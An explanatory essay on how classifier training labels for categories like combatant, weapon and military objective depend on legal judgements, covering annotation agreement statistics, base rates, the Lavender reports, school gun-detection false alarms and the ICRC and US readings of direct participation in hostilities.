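# Labelling Training Data When Category Membership Is a Legal or Moral Judgement

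## How a category becomes a training label

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of categories. Engineers usually build one by collecting examples, asking people to label each with the right category, and adjusting the program until its answers match theirs. People rarely disagree about whether something belongs in a category such as "truck". But armed forces and hospitals also want classifiers for categories such as combatant, hostile vehicle, weapon or malignant lesion, where the right answer depends on intent, function, a reading of the law or a threshold that somebody has to set. Labellers then have to make a judgement that they cannot base on the picture alone, or repeat one that somebody else has made.

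A photograph shows a man standing beside a pickup truck with something long in his hand. An annotator, a person who labels examples, might label him "person", "person carrying a long object", "armed person", "combatant" or "lawful target", and all five labels could be true at once.

An annotator can apply the label "person" almost entirely by looking at the image, given a rule on whether half-hidden figures and reflections count. "Person carrying a long object" also needs a minimum length and a rule for objects that lean against a person's leg. "Armed person" requires the annotator to know what the object is. A rifle, a tripod and a length of pipe can look the same in an image, so an annotator who chooses the rifle is relying on guesses about the region, the person's posture and any vehicle nearby. She also needs a rule for farmers with shotguns. For "combatant", even a perfectly sharp image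 is not enough, because the word describes membership of an armed force and a camera records only clothes and objects. "Lawful target" also depends on what the person is doing at that moment, whether he has surrendered or is wounded, and how the law is interpreted.

Visible weapons make it tempting to go straight from the third label to the fourth. In *Combat Code Compliance*, a doctoral thesis on humanitarian law and the development of targeting software, Afina (2024) imagines a program that searches a city's surveillance footage for members of armed groups among civilians. She lists openly carried firearms among the program's cues, but cautions that the user must read every cue in its wider context.

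### The legal terms

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains, and they have the right to take part in the fighting. A civilian is anyone outside those forces and a few groups that the law treats like them. If there is doubt, a person counts as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers dispute what counts as direct participation. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time, so the test depends more on the object's function than on its appearance.

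The principle of distinction connects these terms. Parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. The *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, which summarises a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes the part about civilians and combatants as Rule 1. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, notes that the principle is customary law and therefore binds all states.

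"Combatant" and "lawful target" are overlapping but different categories. A soldier too badly wounded to fight is still a combatant, but nobody may attack him. A civilian who is firing a mortar may be attacked, even though civilians are not combatants. A dataset with a single class for both categories will mislabel one of these two people whatever the annotators do.

### From class list to accuracy score

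In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper on data and military AI from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, defines data labelling as assigning tags, categories or annotations, and describes it as particularly essential for supervised learning.

A project starts with a list of object classes, the categories that the classifier will assign. Someone then writes an annotation guideline, which explains when each label applies. Annotators use the guideline to label each image, and a file stores the labels. Most projects keep one label per image, so the file doesn't record that an annotator hesitated between rifle and tripod, for example.

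The model is trained on pairs of images and stored labels. For each image, it assigns a probability to every class, and a formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the stored label. A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the stored label. If the stored label is "armed person", the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives that class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps over many images to reduce the average loss.

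To find out how well this went, engineers keep some labelled images out of training, run the finished model on them and count:

accuracy = (held-out images on which the model's class equals the stored label) / (all held-out images)

This formula measures accuracy as agreement with the stored labels, without reference to the man beside the truck. Practitioners call those labels the ground truth, regardless of where they came from.

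Suppose a held-out set of 1,000 images includes 50 of men with shovels that annotators labelled "armed person", and the other 950 labels are right. A model that classifies every image correctly scores 95%, while a model that repeats the annotators' mistake on those 50 and gets the rest right scores 100%. An engineer who chooses between them by accuracy will choose the worse model.

CIGI also describes evaluating a model on data from its actual operating conditions as well as on a standard benchmark. This will expose a model that works only on images like those in the benchmark. But the new images also need labels, and if the annotators follow the same guideline with the same habits, they will again label shovels as rifles.

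### Measuring agreement between annotators

Since the labels are the yardstick, a project needs some way to check the labels themselves. The usual one is to give the same images to two annotators who cannot see each other's work. Percentage agreement is the share of images on which their labels match. Here is an invented result for 100 images and two classes:

| | B: "armed" | B: "not armed" | Total |
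|---|---|---|---|
| **A: "armed"** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **A: "not armed"** | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 + 65 = 85 images, or 85%. Some of that agreement would have come about anyway. A used "armed" for 25% of the images and B for 30%. Had each of them dealt out labels at random at those rates, both would have written "armed" on 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of the images and "not armed" on 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, so they would have matched on 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

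kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the table, kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected from random labelling at the same rates, and a negative value means less than that.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one class is rare, as combatants are in most pictures of a street. If the annotators still disagree on 15 images but agree on "armed" in only 2 and on "not armed" in 83, percentage agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement is about 82.7% and kappa drops to roughly 0.13. The annotators agreed on only 2 of the 17 images that at least one of them called armed, so these labels are a poor basis for training a model to find armed people. Reporting only the 85% would hide this problem.

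Neither figure measures correctness. If two annotators learn from the guideline to treat any long dark object as a weapon, they can reach a kappa of 1 while mislabelling every shovel. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because carelessness is only one of several reasons people disagree over labels.

### Labelling within the choice of a target

In military use, a label is one step in a longer chain of decisions. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides that chain into stages for systems in which software proposes targets and a human operator makes the final decision. Wolf starts from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. The article requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Wolf argues that this duty applies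 at every stage, because a mistake at any of them can end in an attack on civilians.

The first step is legal qualification, the decision that a class of persons or objects falls under a legal category. Commanders can qualify a single bridge or person, but they can also qualify a whole class. For example, they may declare the members of an armed group hostile, after which soldiers may attack any member they have positively identified. If the lawyers get the law wrong at this step, civilians will die even if every later step works as designed.

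Somebody then chooses a method for sorting individuals into the class. Soldiers may judge face to face, analysts may work from data, or software may suggest a classification for an operator to confirm. Each method has its own error rate, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why the software's must be higher.

After choosing a method, the designers choose features. Some features are legally determinative, meaning that they are the facts that make someone a target. If certain people are targets because they transport munitions for an armed group, and a system can detect that transport, then it sorts people by the same fact the lawyers relied on. Other features are proxies. A soldier is a combatant because he belongs to the army, and his uniform is good evidence that he does. Where fighters wear no uniform, the designers have to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's invented example, a person with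 all ten features might have a 90% probability of belonging to the class, a person with nine might have 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and a person with eight might have 70%. Someone has to decide which of these probabilities is high enough.

The next step, which can be called instance classification, is the first to classify an individual. If the software or its operator puts a civilian into the target class, the result is a false positive. In the last step, identification and location, the attacker must find the person or object and make sure it is the right one. NATO's strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war failed at this step. The attackers mistook the embassy for a different building, and nobody had judged the embassy itself to be a military objective.

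Wolf offers the stages as an analytical framework and says they do not describe how states conduct targeting or should conduct it. He finds counterparts for most of them in NATO and United States doctrine. The exception is the separation of classification from identification, probably because a soldier who meets a target in person needs only one of the two.

Wolf's running example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza, according to an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*. The system reportedly learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives from training data and rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being one. The report's accuracy is disputed, and Wolf uses it as an illustration without claiming that it is true. As described, the system depended on a stored label, "known operative", which somebody had attached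 to particular people before training began.

A labelled dataset of this kind holds only the results of instance classification for a set of past cases. Its builders take the legal qualification for granted, because "member of group X" is a useful object class for targeting only if somebody has already decided that attacking the members is lawful. Wolf finds no sign that states use such software to make that decision or envisage doing so, and he thinks people probably settled the status of Hamas operatives without help from Lavender.

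Lawyers probably do make the formal decision about who belongs to a category, but Afina gives a reason to doubt that labelling is cleanly separate from that decision in practice. A client may ask for software that identifies "targetable fighters", and the client and the developers then have to specify which characteristics such fighters have, so their assumptions become part of the definition. If the lawyers' decision covers "members" and does not mention the group's cooks or drivers, whoever writes the annotation guideline has to decide how to label them, and so makes a legal classification, possibly without a lawyer.

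The dataset also largely determines which features the model uses. Annotators follow a guideline on what to look at and what to ignore, but the model learns whatever correlates with the stored labels, including features that nobody chose. In an example from Wolf, most of the targets in the training data belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. The system may then treat the first group's appearance or dress as a sign of being a target. If an army uses the system where the civilians also belong to that group, it will tend to flag them as targets.

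For proxies of this sort, Wolf's first proposed precaution is to establish the rate of false positives. That rate has to be measured against labels, so if the file wrongly lists a civilian as an operative, flagging that civilian will count as a success. The choice of denominator also matters, because Wolf uses the phrase both for the share of non-targets whom a system flags and for the share of flagged people who are not targets. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are targets, and a system flags all of them and 1% of everyone else, the rate is 1% by the first measure and almost half by the second. The second is so high because the 1,990 flagged people include 990 civilians.

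Identification and location are outside the dataset. The label "combatant" on the man beside the pickup truck is no evidence that the man who enters a particular house tonight is the same person. A stored label also doesn't change when the facts do. Afina stresses that whether an attack on something is lawful can change with its function and use, and the same is true of people. If the man left the army a month after the photograph, the file still lists him as a combatant.

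## Classes defined by use, intent or function rather than appearance

How far an image can settle a label depends on what makes something a member of the class. A car is a sedan because of its body shape, so it can't stop being one without a visible change. But a soldier can leave the army and look the same as before. There are at least four possible bases for membership.

Some classes, such as "sedan", are defined by appearance, so a sedan with no engine is still a sedan. Others, such as "rifle", are defined by what the maker built the object to do. A rifle with a jammed bolt belongs to the class, but a plastic replica does not, however realistic it looks. Membership can also depend on present use. A house is a command post only while officers direct troops from it. In other classes, membership depends on intent. A car that its driver means to drive into a crowd may look like any other car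 until the last few seconds.

The words "weapon", "hostile vehicle" and "threat" can each name a class of any of these kinds:

| What fixes membership | "Weapon" | "Hostile vehicle" | "Threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | anything shaped like a gun, replicas included | a vehicle with the enemy's markings | a person who seems to be taking aim |
| Design | a rifle | an enemy tank | a landmine |
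| Present use | a crutch swung at someone's head | a pickup taking ammunition to the front | a man firing at passers-by |
| Intent | a kitchen knife carried for a stabbing | a car meant to be driven into a crowd | an attacker on his way, with empty hands |

An instruction to "label all weapons" leaves annotators to choose a definition of "weapon". If one goes by design and another by present use, they will disagree about whether to label a crutch that someone is using as a weapon, even though neither has misread the picture.

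The label "hostile vehicle" also depends on who controls the vehicle, so a tank's label changes when the other side captures it, even though its design stays the same. "Threat" is even harder to label because it is partly a forecast, like a pathologist's "malignant", and also requires a potential victim. A sentry with a rifle is a threat to an intruder but protects the people asleep behind him. Annotators who agree on everything visible in the photograph can still label him differently if the guideline doesn't specify whose safety to consider.

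### Offensive weapons in English law

The *Prevention of Crime Act 1953*, which English courts have been interpreting for more than seventy years, makes it an offence to have an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. It defines an offensive weapon as any article made or adapted for causing injury to a person, or intended for that use by the person who has it with him.

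Articles made for causing injury are a class defined by design, and an image is often enough to identify one. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Offensive weapons*, a chapter of their criminal law textbook, list rifles, daggers, knuckledusters and flick-knives. But a photograph would not show that some of their other examples are weapons. A swordstick looks like a walking stick until its owner draws the blade, and in one case a man's leather belt turned out to have a detachable buckle in the form of a knuckleduster.

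Adaptation usually leaves a visible trace, such as nails in a chair leg or razor blades in a potato, but an image may not show why someone made the alteration. Ormerod and Laird argue that a milk bottle broken by accident has not been adapted for causing injury, although they concede that the law on the adaptor's intention is uncertain. If they are right, two broken bottles with the same jagged edge can need different labels if one was broken by accident and the other to cause injury.

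Any object can be an offensive weapon if the carrier intends to injure somebody with it. Courts have accepted a cricket bat, a stone and a drum of pepper. The prosecution must prove this intention, and a still image provides little evidence of it. An intention merely to frighten people with the sight of a knife is not enough. A boy who waves a kitchen knife only to scare his classmates is therefore not carrying an offensive weapon, although his school would want to know about the threat.

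The intention can also lapse. Ormerod and Laird imagine a man who sets out from Berkshire with a domestic knife, meaning to use it on someone in Cornwall if the occasion arises. The knife is an offensive weapon while he carries it in public with that intention. It stops being one once he believes there is no longer any possibility of using it to injure anyone, and he may commit no offence by carrying it home. Photographs of the knife on the outward and return journeys would be indistinguishable.

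Better footage does not remove the difficulty. In *R v Kalinga*, high-quality CCTV captured the whole episode. Two men were fighting in a Bournemouth street when a passer-by handed one of them, Anthony Kalinga, the other man's crutch. Kalinga hit his opponent with it within a second or two. A jury convicted him of assault and of having an offensive weapon, but on 1 September 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the weapon conviction, for reasons given by Hickinbottom (2026). Since 1975, courts have read the offence as covering people who carry something with intent to injure before any occasion to use it has arisen. Someone who picks up an object to use it at once commits an assault, and having the object is part of that assault.

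Hickinbottom also reviewed a 2016 case in which a man carried a cricket bat 30 metres from a house to a street fight and hit someone with it, and his conviction stood. Single frames of the two men in mid-swing would look much the same, and most annotators would label both "weapon". The cases differed in the time before the blow. Video can record that, and the timer on the Bournemouth footage helped decide the appeal. But the timer is useful only to someone who knows the rule, and the trial judge misapplied the rule even with the footage available. Sharper footage would not have helped, because the dispute was over what the law required.

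Ormerod and Laird argue that jurors must agree on why an article counts as a weapon. If some think it was made or adapted for injury, and the others think only that the defendant intended it for injury, the prosecution has not proved its case. Annotation files rarely contain such a safeguard, so two annotators who write "weapon" for those different reasons count as agreeing, which raises the project's kappa.

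### False alarms in school gun detection

Several American companies sell software that searches school camera footage for guns. Guns are defined by their design and have a fairly distinctive shape, so they should be much easier to identify on camera than the category "offensive weapon". Some of the recorded false alarms were plain mistakes of perception, but others involved disagreement over what the software was supposed to find.

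On 20 October 2025, software from the company Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of crisps. According to a timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police department colleague had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon". Police drew their guns, searched the boy and found nothing. School officials said that the principal had not known about the cancellation, but Allen and three other students later filed a lawsuit alleging that she overrode it.

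Omnilert's spokesman blamed the alert on the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the boy was holding it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The state's inspector general for education disagreed about the bag. The Baltimore Banner reported that investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, with an unidentified item sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. If the software's class was "gun", it made a perceptual mistake on either account.

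The system's class may have been "things that look like guns" rather than "gun". In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*, Omnilert explains that its human reviewers are meant to see "anything that could be a firearm". That class is defined by appearance, so a bag of crisps belongs to it if it looks enough like a gun. The company could therefore maintain that the system "operated as designed", as quoted in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*. The superintendent similarly described software that looks for "certain elements", which people then have to verify.

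There is a good reason to define the class broadly, since missing a real gun can lead to deaths and a second look takes a minute. But the reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes, so the footage probably held enough information to tell the bag from a gun. The error was in the software's image recognition, and the broad definition meant that such errors routinely reached people's phones. The harm also depended on a communication failure. A message that meant "this could be a gun, please check" reached the officers as a report of an armed person, after the reviewers had already rejected it.

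The choice of class also changes what the error statistics mean. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required staff to call the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents the same investigation as finding that 99% of alerts were false positives. These claims differ because an alert about a visiting officer's holstered pistol would require no call to the police, although the software would have found a real gun. If an engineer scored the alerts against the class "could be a firearm", many of the supposed errors would count as correct.

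In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida went into lockdown after a system from a different company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet as a gun*, explains that ZeroEyes trained its model on images of more than 100 types of firearm and that its human analysts confirm each alert before it goes out. In this case, both the model and the analysts' check failed. The student wore camouflage and held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to the police report obtained by WKMG News 6 (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown*, 2025). He told the officer he was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film.

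The alert wrongly identified the student's clarinet as a gun. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a ZeroEyes co-founder defended the alert by saying that the image resembled "a shooter about to do something bad". That is a judgement about a threat, and the student's clothes and posture supported it better than his clarinet supported the label "gun". A company that trains its system on firearms but defends its alerts by how the person looks is using two classes, and buyers should ask for the error rate of each.

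Design classes can also fail through missed detections. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) recounts the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student killed a 16-year-old and then himself. Omnilert's system was running, but the pistol never came into view of the cameras that were searching for guns. Neither the definition nor the model's perception was to blame, because a gun in a bag still belongs to the class but a camera can't see it. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports another false alarm, at Parkville High School a few weeks after Kenwood, but doesn't identify the trigger, so the case isn't evidence for either explanation.

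### Military objectives and dual-use objects

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if attacking it would offer a definite military advantage.

Three of these four routes match kinds of class already described. Nature is close to design and covers things such as tanks and ammunition depots. Use means present use. Lawyers generally understand purpose as intended future use, so a school that a brigade plans to occupy next week can qualify while it is still empty. The fourth route, location, matches none of those kinds. A mountain pass can contribute to military action because of where it lies, which an analyst learns from a map and the course of the fighting.

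The requirement of a definite advantage makes the label even harder to infer from an image, because the advantage depends on the attacker's situation as well as the object. An army that needs a bridge for its own advance tomorrow gains nothing by destroying it today. If the army's plan changes, the label may change too, even though the bridge looks the same. A model therefore could not identify a military objective from the object alone, however much sensor data it had.

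Militaries often call objects that serve both soldiers and civilians "dual-use", but Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* that international law recognises no such category. They describe several different things that the term covers. Bridges and airports can serve both groups by their nature. An apartment building becomes dual-use when an armed group stores weapons in part of it. Banks, bakeries and oil wells may sustain an armed group while civilians depend on them just as much, and it is still contested whether armies may attack such "war-sustaining" objects. An object class called "dual-use" would thus mix a judgement about design, a finding about present use and an unresolved legal argument, and users could not tell which of these a given label was based on.

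Hathaway and colleagues compiled a dataset on US airstrikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018, using the military's press releases, its civilian-casualty reports and reporting from the ground. They discuss the objects under fourteen headings, including water infrastructure, medical facilities, vehicles and terrain. Press releases are an awkward source of labels for a building's current use because they record the attacker's description of the building, which is often what is in dispute.

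A 2017 airstrike in Syria shows how differently two parties can describe the same building. In March of that year, the US-led coalition bombed a three-storey building near Raqqa. The coalition described it as a headquarters and weapons store of the armed group ISIS, where more than 30 militants typically stayed, and maintained that only ISIS used it and that no civilians were harmed. Human Rights Watch visited the site several times and interviewed more than a dozen survivors and witnesses. Its investigators found that the building had been a boarding school until 2011 and had since housed displaced families. Residents reported some ISIS presence, and the investigators documented the deaths of at least 40 civilians, including 16 children. The coalition later admitted 40 civilian deaths and called the target a "militant multifunctional center".

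The building was designed as a school and was being used as a home, and part of it may have been an ISIS facility. A dataset with one label per image would keep only one of these descriptions. If that label came from the coalition's first statement, a model that learned to ignore the families would score well against it.

In 2026 a dispute arose over data centres, whose use cannot be seen even from inside the building. In early March, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, amid claims that commercial cloud services were supporting AI-assisted military targeting. The resulting outages affected banks, payment services and food-delivery apps. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that a commercial data centre can become a military objective if it materially supports military intelligence, planning or targeting. She adds that the public record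 does not establish that these facilities were doing so, and that an attacker without sufficient information must treat a facility as civilian. An attack on a data centre that qualified would still be subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions.

She worries more about how anyone would find out whether a data centre is in military use. Cloud providers move work between sites according to demand and hide those movements for commercial and security reasons, so neither an attacker nor an outside observer can easily learn which data or algorithms a site is processing at a given moment. An annotator can label "data centre" from a satellite image with some confidence, but a label for military use would require the operator's internal records and might be out of date within the hour.

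Buzatu rejects treating every shared data centre as civilian, because that ignores real military support, and she also rejects treating them all as military, because the law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt. She recommends that states separate military from civilian computing as far as feasible, and cites South Korea's dedicated defence data centre as a useful example. Separation would also make labelling easier, because a building that did only military work would have a stable function to label.

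### A thousand identical cars

Suppose 1,000 cars pass a checkpoint, 2 of them carry bombs, and all 1,000 look identical in the camera's images. A classifier that receives only the image gets the same input for every car, so it cannot distinguish the 2 with bombs from the rest. It can flag every car, raising 2 true alarms and 998 false ones, or flag none and miss both bombs. If it flags a random 10%, on average it will catch 10% of the bombs, and still only 1 in 500 of its alarms will be true.

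Better training does not help. Even with perfect labels, taken from a search of every car, the model minimises its loss by giving each car a 0.002 probability of carrying a bomb, for an average loss of about 0.014. If it flags only cars with a probability above 0.5, it is 99.8% accurate but finds no bombs. Real images differ in small ways, and with only two positive examples a flexible model may learn to rely on the tree that happened to stand behind both cars. It would then score better in training but do no better at the next checkpoint.

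To separate the cars, the checkpoint needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a chemical sensor or a dog. Let this evidence have a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 99% of the cars with bombs, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it stays silent for 99% of the others:

true alarms = 0.99 × 2 ≈ 2

false alarms = 0.01 × 998 ≈ 10

About 12 cars set off an alarm and 2 of them carry bombs, so about one alarm in six is correct. An alarm greatly raises the probability of a bomb, from 0.2% to about 17%, but bombs are so rare that 1% of the cars without bombs outnumber all the cars with them. For half the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.8%.

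Whether it is good enough for one alarm in six to be correct depends on what follows an alarm. For every two bombers, the alarms also flag ten innocent drivers, who lose a few minutes if guards search their cars but are attacked if a drone fires instead.

Baltimore's city schools have similar numbers for Evolv's walk-through scanners, which do not rely on cameras. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, 14,000 students pass through them each morning and about 30% trigger an alert. Nearly all of these alerts, some 4,200 a day, are for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. In the previous school year the scanners found no weapons at all. School officials attribute this to deterrence, and they may be right, but the result would be the same if students had no weapons to bring or if the scanners missed the ones they brought.

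### Behaviour and context as evidence of intent

A supporter of automated classification can fairly object that the example of the thousand cars is misleading, because real attackers soon stop looking like everyone else. They circle a building, drive alone in a heavily laden car or ignore an order to stop. People routinely infer intentions from observable behaviour and context, and so do courts, as in the case of the man who walked towards a fight with a cricket bat.

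This is correct, so it is too strong to say that machines cannot detect intent. But the English cases show the risk of treating evidence of an intention as the intention itself. In 1958 a judge suggested that if someone had used an article to cause injury, he must have had it with him for that purpose. Some later courts treated this as a rule. In 1975 the Lord Chief Justice called that reading too wide, and Ormerod and Laird now describe use as possible evidence of intent "but no more than that". Telling annotators to mark every car that ignores an order to stop as "hostile" repeats the courts' mistake, because the labels record driving behaviour but the model's users will take them as a record of intentions.

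A behavioural cue is less useful the more innocent people share it. Suppose that 80% of bombers circle the block first, and so do 5% of other drivers, mostly because they are looking for parking. Among the thousand cars, an average of 1.6 bombers and 50 other people would circle the block. A second cue with the same rates would cut the group to about 1.3 bombers and 2.5 others if the cues were independent among innocent drivers. They often aren't, because a lost driver will circle the block, slow down and stare at buildings.

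In war, the behaviour of civilians and fighters overlaps more. Fleeing families load their cars until the suspension sags, drive fast past soldiers and travel at odd hours. In Kabul in August 2021, American analysts mistook an aid worker's ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing, and the drone strike that followed killed him and nine others. Armed groups also have reason to increase the overlap, and Hathaway and colleagues describe some that exploit the difficulty of telling their members from civilians. Once fighters learn which behaviour attracts attention, they can avoid it, and error rates measured on earlier data will then be too low.

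Context can also help by narrowing the group before anyone looks for cues. If an informant correctly reports that both bombs are in a convoy of 20 cars, the same 99% sensor produces about 2 true alarms and only 0.2 false ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are right. The informant's report then improves the result more than any improvement to the sensor could. If he is wrong and the convoy carries no bombs, every alarm from it will be false, and the guards will not be able to tell this from the sensor's tested error rates.

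## Direct participation in hostilities as an annotation guideline

Both Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines the phrase, so whoever writes an annotation guideline for it has to choose a definition. For example, guards who search every car at a checkpoint will learn which ones carry bombs, but whether the mechanic who serviced one of those cars took a direct part in hostilities depends on how they read the law.

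Between 2003 and 2008, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held five meetings on what counts as direct participation in hostilities, each with 40 to 50 legal experts from universities, armed forces, governments and non-governmental organisations. *Crowdsourced War*, by Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, recounts that the ICRC wanted a consensus document but gave up when the experts failed to agree. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) therefore presents the organisation's own view, and it is not legally binding.

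### The ICRC's three conditions

The ICRC applies the phrase "direct participation" to specific acts, not to a person's status or sympathies. An act has to meet three conditions to qualify.

The ICRC calls the first criterion the threshold of harm. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects from attack. Military harm need not be serious or violent, so clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's telephones is enough. The harm does not have to occur, as long as one could reasonably expect it. Cutting off a town's electricity does not meet the threshold if it has no military effect, although it may well be illegal. A villager's refusal to act as an informant does not meet it either, whatever his motives.

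Direct causation means that the act must bring about the harm in one causal step, or form an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does. Without the second alternative, the condition would miss most of the people involved in a modern attack. One person may steer a drone while others collect data, mark the target with a laser and pass on orders, and the ICRC counts them all as direct participants. The condition excludes people who only build up an army's ability to fight, for example by financing it or making its weapons.

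Whether a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities doesn't depend on whether the army needed the help. Soldiers cannot fight without food, but a civilian who cooks for them beside the trenches takes no direct part. A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if several others are watching the same road. Distance in time or space doesn't decide the question either, since a person who lays a mine directly causes an explosion that may come weeks later.

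The last condition is belligerent nexus, meaning that the act's purpose must be to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Police and bank robbers who shoot at each other during a war are not taking part in it. The ICRC distinguishes this purpose from the person's state of mind. A civilian forced to help fighters can lose protection, although a driver who doesn't know there is a bomb in his van keeps it. Annotators can judge purpose more easily than state of mind, because the ICRC wants the judgement to rest on facts that someone else could verify. But they still need more than a picture, because refugees who crowd a road can delay an army as effectively as villagers who block it to cover the insurgents' retreat, and only the villagers' act has a belligerent nexus.

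Sometimes the label depends on the attacker's weapons. Civilians who voluntarily stand in front of a building to keep infantry out are a physical obstacle, and the ICRC accepts that they may be participating directly. If the attack comes from an aircraft, the same civilians don't physically obstruct it. They remain protected because they only make the attack harder to justify, since the attacker has to weigh their likely deaths.

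### "For such time" and continuous combat function

A civilian who meets all three conditions loses protection only while the act lasts, which the ICRC takes to include preparing for that specific act and travelling to and from it. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for tomorrow's attack counts as preparation, even if nobody has chosen the target yet, but moving bombs from a factory to a store for some future use does not.

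Once the act is over, the civilian regains protection until the next one. Critics call this the "revolving door". The ICRC maintains that it is an intended part of the law, because an army can't reliably predict whether a civilian who has fought before will fight again.

A rule that protected people between hostile acts would greatly benefit full-time fighters in an armed group, so the ICRC treats them differently. Armed groups seldom keep formal membership rolls or wear consistent uniforms, so the ICRC defines membership by what a person does. Someone has a continuous combat function if their lasting role in the group is to prepare, carry out or command hostile acts. Such people are not civilians, and the enemy may attack them for as long as they keep the role, even while they sleep. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped for fighting can have this function before his first attack.

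In the ICRC's view, an armed group's recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians, however closely they work with the fighters, because they do not have a combat function. The same applies to people who make or smuggle weapons outside specific operations. Members of a state's army are combatants whatever their jobs, so an army cook is a lawful target, unlike a cook for an armed group.

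### The American reading

Hathaway and colleagues describe a range of positions between a narrow reading, which they identify mainly with the ICRC, and a broad one, for which their main example is the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*. They criticise the broad reading, which they think took shape in the counterterrorism campaigns after 2001 and endangers far too many people now that civilians can help an army with their phones. The Department has not accepted significant parts of the ICRC's guidance as an accurate account of customary law. The two sides disagree on four points.

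The Department does not require an act to cause harm in a single step for it to count as direct participation. It counts acts that are an integral part of combat operations or that contribute "effectively and substantially" to the enemy's ability to conduct or sustain them. Depending on the context, these can include training and logistics, but they generally do not include buying war bonds or working in a munitions factory far from the fighting. However, the *Manual* quotes a 1989 memorandum whose author considered the civilian staff of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, important enough to be lawful targets.

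Kenneth Watkin, a scholar whose work the Department draws on, argues that bombing is a group activity, because a suicide bomber needs people to scout the target, hide him and make his explosive belt. He therefore considers it artificial to count only the person who sets off the bomb as a direct participant. The ICRC answers that a standard such as "materially facilitating harm" would cover the whole war effort and strip large parts of the population of protection. Both objections have force, and the ICRC's own position is less strict than "one causal step" suggests. Hathaway and colleagues point out that the ICRC counts even making and transporting weapons when these are integral to a specific operation. It is therefore useful for an annotator to ask whether the help was tied to a particular attack.

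The narrow and broad readings differ on how long a civilian's participation lasts. Suppose a civilian plants a single roadside bomb. On the narrow reading, as Hathaway and colleagues describe it, his participation begins when he sets out and ends when he returns. This is somewhat narrower than the ICRC's text, which also covers gathering intelligence and preparing equipment for that particular attack. On the broad reading, participation extends before and after the act for as long as there is a causal connection to it, so it includes early planning and buying materials. The period during which the enemy may attack him can therefore grow from hours to weeks.

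The Department rejects a "revolving door" of protection and holds that anyone who shows a pattern of direct participation can be attacked between acts as well as during them. Otherwise, it argues, a farmer who fights at night would be better protected while asleep than a regular soldier. Watkin compares the ICRC's rule to a fairground shooting gallery in which soldiers must wait for their opponent to pop up. The ICRC accepts a version of this argument for members of armed groups, so the dispute concerns only civilians who fight repeatedly without having a lasting combat role. Israel's Supreme Court took a middle position in December 2006. In its view, a civilian who takes part sporadically and then detaches himself regains protection, but one who commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests in between remains open to attack during the rests.

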